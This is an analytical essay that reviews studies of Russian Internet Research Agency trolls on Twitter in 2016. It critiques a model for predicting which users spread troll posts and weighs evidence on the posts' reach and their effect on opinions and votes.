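In the prediction paper, Badawy and colleagues tried to pick out spreaders from everything else they knew about a user. They sorted their features into five groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Profile facts such as followers, accounts followed, total posts and account age |
| Language | Word counts from LIWC, a program that measures categories such as anger, anxiety and positive emotion |
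| Activity | Average characters, hashtags, mentions and links per tweet |
| Engagement | How much, how long and how steadily others retweeted, mentioned, quoted or replied to the user |
| Other | Political label, bot score and number of tweets in the sample |

They measured steadiness with the h-index, which academics normally use to rank researchers by citations. Here a user's index is the largest number h for which others retweeted them at least h times on each of h days. In an example from the slides, someone whose daily retweets over a week are 100, 60, 50, 40, 27, 4 and 2 has an index of 5.

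The team built five models. The first used only metadata, and each later model added the next group of features. To keep the task manageable, the researchers started with about 34,000 spreaders and 38,000 other users, all with bot scores. Gradient boosting did best of the four standard methods they tried. It builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The team trained it on nine tenths of the users, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing.

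The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random spreader above a random non-spreader) was 85% with metadata alone. It rose to 89% with the first four groups of features, and to 96% when the model also had the political label, bot score and tweet count.

The political label was the most useful feature, with over a quarter of the total importance. Follower count, total posts and bot score came next, with roughly 5% to 10% each. Users were more likely to spread troll posts if they were conservative, posted a lot, followed many accounts and had a high bot score. They were less likely to do so if they had many followers, an old account or long tweets.

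Much of this is unsurprising. About 95% of the spreaders had a conservative label, compared with about 22% of the other labelled users. A rule that guessed "spreader" for every conservative would correctly classify about 95% of spreaders and 78% of non-spreaders. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two rates, here about 86%, which is slightly higher than the AUC of the whole metadata model. Activity also helps the prediction because someone who retweets constantly has more chances to retweet a troll. Spreaders had about 300 posts each in the sample, against an average of about eight for all users.

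Besides the trolls' focus on conservatives, the authors warn that LIWC may work poorly on short texts and that the 2016 election may have been a special case. The model has other problems they do not discuss.

One problem is that the political labels were partly circular. Retweeting TEN_GOP could push a user towards a conservative label, which the model then used to predict whether the user had retweeted a troll. The effect was probably small because these users were so active, but the team could have avoided it by removing those retweets before labelling users.

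Timing is a bigger problem. Badawy and colleagues ask who "will become susceptible", but the features and the retweets come from the same weeks, and the bot scores came later, so the model classifies users after the event. To test whether it can forecast, the team would have had to use features from September, for example, to predict who first retweeted a troll in October.

#### The test on all 5.7 million users

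The researchers then ran the models on the whole sample, where spreaders are only 0.7% of users. The full model's AUC rose to 98%, but the way they handled missing data probably inflated this figure.

The researchers had bot scores for about 85% of spreaders but only about 37,000 of the 5.7 million non-spreaders, because scoring everyone would have taken too long. They gave all remaining users the average score. Almost everyone with exactly that score was therefore a non-spreader, while nearly half of those with any other score were spreaders. A program could get an AUC of about 92% just by checking whether a user's score was measured or filled in, without learning anything about bots.

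The team also ran the models after dropping every user with missing data instead of filling the gaps. The AUC then ranged from 84% to 91%. These runs used far fewer people, but 91% is a more believable figure for the full model than 98%.

Even an excellent AUC would leave a platform with a practical difficulty, because spreaders are so rare. Suppose that a program caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 10% of everyone else, which is roughly what an AUC of 96% allows:

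- **Spreaders flagged:** 90% of 40,224, or about 36,000.
- **Other users flagged:** 10% of 5,706,773, or about 571,000.

The platform would flag about 607,000 people, and only 6% of them would be spreaders. That might be acceptable for showing them a short notice about foreign accounts, but it would be a poor basis for restricting accounts or telling people they had fallen for Russian propaganda.

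## How far the posts reached and whether they changed views or votes

The IRA's Twitter posts could win votes for Trump only if people saw and read them and some then changed their minds or decided not to vote. Ferrara's group directly measured only retweets of the posts. Other researchers have since measured feeds, opinions and votes, and most of their findings suggest that the posts changed few minds.

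### What the IRA wanted, and what Ferrara's group claimed

The IRA's aims are much better documented than its results. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) found that the IRA tried to harm Clinton and help Trump "at the direction of the Kremlin", as WABE reported in *Senate Report*, and that it used race and other divisive issues to set Americans against each other. The committee called the IRA's activity "almost invariably supportive" of Trump. That can only describe posts about the candidates, since most of the IRA's tweets were not about the election.

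Mueller found that the IRA ran a general effort to undermine the US electoral system in 2014 and 2015 and favoured Trump by early 2016, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*.

Ferrara's group was inconsistent about whether it had studied the campaign's effects. In the prediction paper, the researchers say they do not discuss what effect the trolls had. In the abstracts of the other two papers, they say they "explore the effects" of the campaign. In the body of the full-year paper, Badawy and colleagues narrow this to effects on the political conversation on Twitter, and they leave exposure and the influence of peers to future work.

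Ferrara made a stronger claim in a 2018 paper on bots in Catalonia's independence referendum. He, Massimo Stella and Manlio De Domenico wrote that such manipulation can affect "millions of people's voting behavior", although they had not measured how anyone voted. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) quote that line among several confident claims about influence campaigns. They object that such claims rest largely on what the trolls posted and how often people engaged with it.

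### The trolls' place in the retweet network

In the full-year paper, Badawy and colleagues tried to measure the trolls' influence by working out how close they were to the centre of the retweet network. They used k-core decomposition, which removes users from the edge of a network inward. A k-core is the largest group of users in which everyone has at least k links to others in the group. To find the 2-core, a program removes everyone with fewer than two links, then repeats this until everyone left has at least two links to the others who remain.

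Suppose Hana, Ivo, Jo and Kim are all linked to one another. Hana has also retweeted a troll, Tex, and so have four people with no other links.

| User | Links at the start | After one removal | After two removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ivo, Jo and Kim | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Tex (troll) | 5 | 1 | removed |
| Four other retweeters | 1 each | removed | removed |

Tex starts with more links than anyone else, but he loses four of them in the first removal and drops out in the next. Hana and her friends form a 3-core, and Tex belongs to the outermost layer. A troll with thousands of retweeters can therefore still be on the edge of the network if most of those retweeters have few other links.

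Badawy and colleagues repeated this for each month of 2016, using all the retweets up to that point, and calculated what share of each layer were trolls and what share were spreaders. Trolls remained most prominent in the outer layers all year, while spreaders moved inwards and dominated the core by December.

The spreaders' dominance is partly a product of the sample. The team built it around the trolls, so spreaders make up just over half of the network's users (720,558 of 1,407,190). The monthly networks also only grow, so a user could move inwards or stay put but never move outwards. Trolls could have moved inwards too but didn't, so the contrast between the two groups is probably real within this sample.

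It would have been fairer to try this on the election-term sample. Spreaders were only 0.7% of its users, but they posted so much more than everyone else that they may well have been near the centre there too.

### Who had the posts in their feeds

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, came much closer to measuring whether people saw the posts, which an account's central position in the network doesn't show. The study covered 1,496 Americans who had answered several surveys by the polling firm YouGov during 2016 and agreed to share their Twitter names. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made by the accounts these people followed in the eight months before the election, and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to the IRA. They counted every match as an exposure,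 whether or not the person had read the post.

About 63% of the respondents had at least one IRA post in their feed, which scales up to about 32 million American Twitter users. In the abstracts of their first and last papers, Ferrara's group says that an "ideologically broad swath" of users were exposed to the trolls, but neither paper measured exposure. Eady and colleagues' figure supports the claim only in the weakest sense of "exposed", because most of those people had very few IRA posts in their feeds.

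The top 1% of respondents received 70% of all the exposures, and the top 10% received 98%. Combined with the total number of posts, those shares imply roughly these averages:

| Respondents | Share of exposures | IRA posts per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% (about 135 people) | 28% | 1,400 |
| Other 90% (about 1,350 people) | 2% | 10 |

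An average of 32,000 posts is more than 130 a day. The 15 people at the top probably followed very many accounts, or accounts that constantly retweeted the IRA, and they can't have read everything in their feeds.

Few people saw the trolls' posts by following the trolls themselves. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people followed. Spreaders were therefore the main channel between the IRA and the American public, which is a good reason to study them, as Ferrara's group did. But the number of spreaders is a poor measure of reach, because a retweet by someone with 50,000 followers puts a post in far more feeds than one by someone with 50. In the prediction paper, users with many followers were less likely to be spreaders.

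Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. This comparison uses the party that people named in a survey, so it avoids the circular labels in Ferrara's papers. Because 15 people received most of the posts, a few extreme cases could have driven the averages. But Eady and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the logarithm of exposures, which greatly reduces the weight of those cases. They also looked for a second peak among strong Democrats and didn't find one.

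This seems to conflict with the full-year sample, where most spreaders were liberal, but both results could be right. Eady and colleagues counted posts, and conservatives probably made most of the retweets even in the full-year sample, although they were a minority of the spreaders. A survey of 1,496 people could also miss a small group on the left who saw a lot of IRA material.

Even when the IRA was most active, its posts were a small part of the political content people saw. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median respondent's feed contained no IRA posts.

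### Whether the posts changed opinions or votes

Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed more. They compared each person's answers in April 2016 with their answers in late October and with the vote they reported after the election. This comparison removes the influence of anything that stays fixed, such as age or upbringing.

The surveys covered eight issues, including the wall on the Mexican border and Trump's proposed ban on Muslims entering the country. Respondents also said where they thought Trump and Clinton stood on each issue, which shows how far apart they thought the candidates were. Greater exposure was not associated with a move towards Trump's positions or with a wider perceived gap between the candidates. For all but one of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which social scientists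 usually regard as small.

They found no meaningful link with voting either. Their model's estimate of the change in Trump's vote was -0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from -1.15 to 0.78. Two other measures, one of which counted people who stayed at home or chose a third party, gave about -0.4.

Eady and colleagues compare these estimates with Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin to judge whether the trolls could have decided the election. They wrongly call Wisconsin his closest win; he won Michigan and Pennsylvania by less. Wisconsin is still the right test, because Clinton needed all three states. Eady and colleagues also write that the effect was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, which doesn't fit an interval that reaches 0.78. If the interval is right, the estimate alone can't quite exclude an effect as large as the Wisconsin margin.

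However, the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. Suppose that the true effect was 0.78 points, and that all of it came from Clinton supporters who switched to Trump. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so it moves the margin by two. The margin among all voters would then have moved by

0.78 × 2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 points

This is less than half of what Clinton needed to win Wisconsin, if Twitter users there were typical in their exposure, response to it and turnout. On this reading, the result is stronger evidence against a decisive effect than Eady and colleagues' comparison suggests.

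But the interval accounts only for chance, not bias. Nobody assigned the posts at random, and people who followed accounts that retweeted trolls may have been changing their views for other reasons. The estimates also depend mainly on the few people with heavy exposure, most of them strong Republicans who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. They are much weaker evidence of how the posts would have affected undecided voters, or whether trolls posing as black activists persuaded anyone not to vote. They cover only Twitter, while the IRA was also active on Facebook and Instagram.

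Bail and colleagues reached a similar result with a different group. They used surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave them the identities of IRA accounts that it had not made public, so they could see who had followed, liked or retweeted a troll, or had come across one through a friend's mention. They examined six outcomes:

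- **Feelings about the other party:** a rating from 0 to 100, and how unhappy people would be if, for example, a relative married one of its supporters.
- **Political views:** a scale from liberal to conservative, and agreement with ten political statements.
- **Behaviour on Twitter:** how many political accounts people followed, and what share of those accounts were on their own side.

None of the six changed noticeably among people who had interacted with trolls. But the main comparison included only 44 such people, because Bail and colleagues excluded anyone who had interacted with a troll before the first survey. A simple comparison of 44 people with the 1,106 others would have a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest effect. The study is also poor evidence about 2016, because by late 2017 the election was a year in the past and Twitter's suspensions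 had cut the number of IRA accounts active on a typical day from about 300 to 100.

To address both problems, the researchers used additional YouGov surveys from before and after that month to track how liberal or conservative people called themselves between February 2016 and April 2018. These surveys included 213 people who had interacted with trolls, and the researchers again found no effect, though self-described ideology is one of the harder things to change.

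In their data, the best predictors of interacting with a troll were following mostly political accounts on one's own side, being interested in politics, and using Twitter often. Republicans were only slightly more likely than Democrats to have interacted with one, and the difference could be due to chance. In the prediction paper, by contrast, the political label was by far the most useful feature, probably because the election-term sample contained so little material for liberals.

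### The evidence that the trolls had an effect

Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Twitter Users’ Behavior Before and After Contact*, found changes in users whom the IRA had contacted. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, describe these as changes in how often the users tweeted and in the sentiment of their tweets. But Dutta and colleagues say they did not set out to establish cause, and someone who tweets more after an exchange with a troll may simply have been getting more interested in the election.

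#### Retweets and opinion polls

In *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), Damian Ruck and colleagues looked for an effect on the whole electorate by comparing weekly retweets of the IRA with national polls. Rises in retweets came about a week before rises in Trump's support, and every 25,000 extra retweets predicted a gain for him of about one percentage point. Changes in the polls did not predict later retweets, which is what one would expect if the trolls were influencing voters. Retweets did not predict changes in Clinton's support, although much of the IRA's material attacked her.

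The size of this effect is hard to believe. The full-year sample contains 3.5 million retweets of trolls, or about 68,000 a week. If every 25,000 retweets added a point for Trump, the trolls would have gained him nearly three points among all voters in an average week. That is far above the top of Eady and colleagues' interval, which covers only Twitter users.

The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn’t demonstrably push Trump’s poll numbers higher* (2019) makes several more objections. The correlation was weak, with retweets accounting for about 27% of the variation in Trump's support. The researchers seem to have averaged all available polls, including many from a series that consistently overstated his support. The IRA's most retweeted post before the election, with 97,498 retweets, came from a troll posing as a liberal black woman, and it is unclear why that would help Trump.

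The Post's most important objection is that the same events could have driven both the retweets and the polls. If a convention or a terrorist attack excites conservatives, they can retweet within minutes, but polls take days to conduct and publish. Retweets would then come first even if they influenced no one.

#### Russian holidays and betting odds

Almond and colleagues had a cleverer way of dealing with common causes of trolling and opinion shifts. IRA staff posted less on Russian public holidays, most of which have no significance in American politics. If American opinion regularly shifts on those days, the drop in trolling is a plausible reason.

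Researchers found that trolling fell by 35% on Russian holidays. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to US citizens, the implied chance of a Republican winning the presidency was about 0.9 percentage points lower on those days, and a Democrat's chance was about a point higher. Odds in a smaller Iowa market moved the same way. American holidays made no difference to the PredictIt odds. If a one-third drop in trolling lowered the Republican chance by about one percentage point, removing all trolling might lower it by about three, though the researchers offer this only as a rough extrapolation.

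The dates of the holidays are a serious weakness. The election analysis uses 15 holidays, from January 2015 to 12 June 2016. Seven came before Trump announced his candidacy in June 2015, and an eighth came that November, before the period when Mueller describes the IRA as favouring him. The authors had to drop 4 November 2016, the only Russian holiday in the autumn campaign, because they lacked betting data for the days after it. So their result can't show what the trolls did for Trump in the months when Ferrara's group collected its first sample.

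Fifteen holidays is also a very small sample, and some are so close together (1 and 9 May, for example) that the same days serve as the comparison for both. The study measured betting odds rather than votes, and a one-point change in a candidate's chance of winning usually reflects a much smaller change in expected votes. Traders who follow politics on Twitter might also react to a quiet day there even if no voter did. Almond and colleagues found no effect on the early odds for the 2020 election, or on a daily index of how happy English-language tweets are.

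They do not attribute the change in odds to the tweets in their data, because the IRA's holidays presumably also affected its work on Facebook and Instagram, which they could not measure. If the effect is real, it may have come from another platform, which would make it compatible with Eady and colleagues' result for Twitter.

#### Jamieson's case

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the best-known argument that Russia swung the election. In her book *Cyberwar* (2018), she concludes that this is likely but not certain, according to the center's article *In ‘Cyberwar,’ Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump’s Victory*.

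In *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*, Jamieson (2019) argues that Clinton probably lost votes because Russia turned the balance of messages against her. Research on earlier campaigns shows that news coverage affects which issues voters consider important, and that candidates tend to lose support when that balance turns against them. Up to one in eight voters were still undecided near the end of the campaign, and even a small loss could matter because about 78,000 votes in three states would have changed the result.

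Her argument is much stronger for the hacked emails than for the trolls. Russian military intelligence, which is separate from the IRA, stole emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks began publishing them on 7 October 2016. Major newspapers and broadcasters covered them for weeks, so the emails reached far more voters than TEN_GOP did.

Jamieson's evidence about the trolls mainly shows whom they targeted and how many people responded. For example, of the 40 IRA Facebook advertisements that appeared more than 10,000 times in October 2016, 28 were aimed at black Americans, and some IRA posts urged them not to vote. This is good evidence that the IRA tried to keep black voters at home, but she does not show that anyone stayed at home because of it. The only TEN_GOP tweet she quotes is from May 2017, six months after the election.

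### Alarm as an effect of the campaign

The campaign may also have affected Americans once they learned of it. According to CJR, a journalism magazine at Columbia University, a "virtual cottage industry" grew up after Trump's win to assign blame for it, and Russian trolls were among those most often blamed. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. In their view, the belief that Russia chose the president made people doubt that Trump's win was legitimate and trust elections less, and it may have made Americans more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020.

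This would have served the IRA's aim of undermining confidence in American elections, even if its posts changed no votes. Eady and colleagues did not measure this effect, which would be hard to isolate because the hacked emails and Trump's claims of fraud also gave people reasons to distrust the results.
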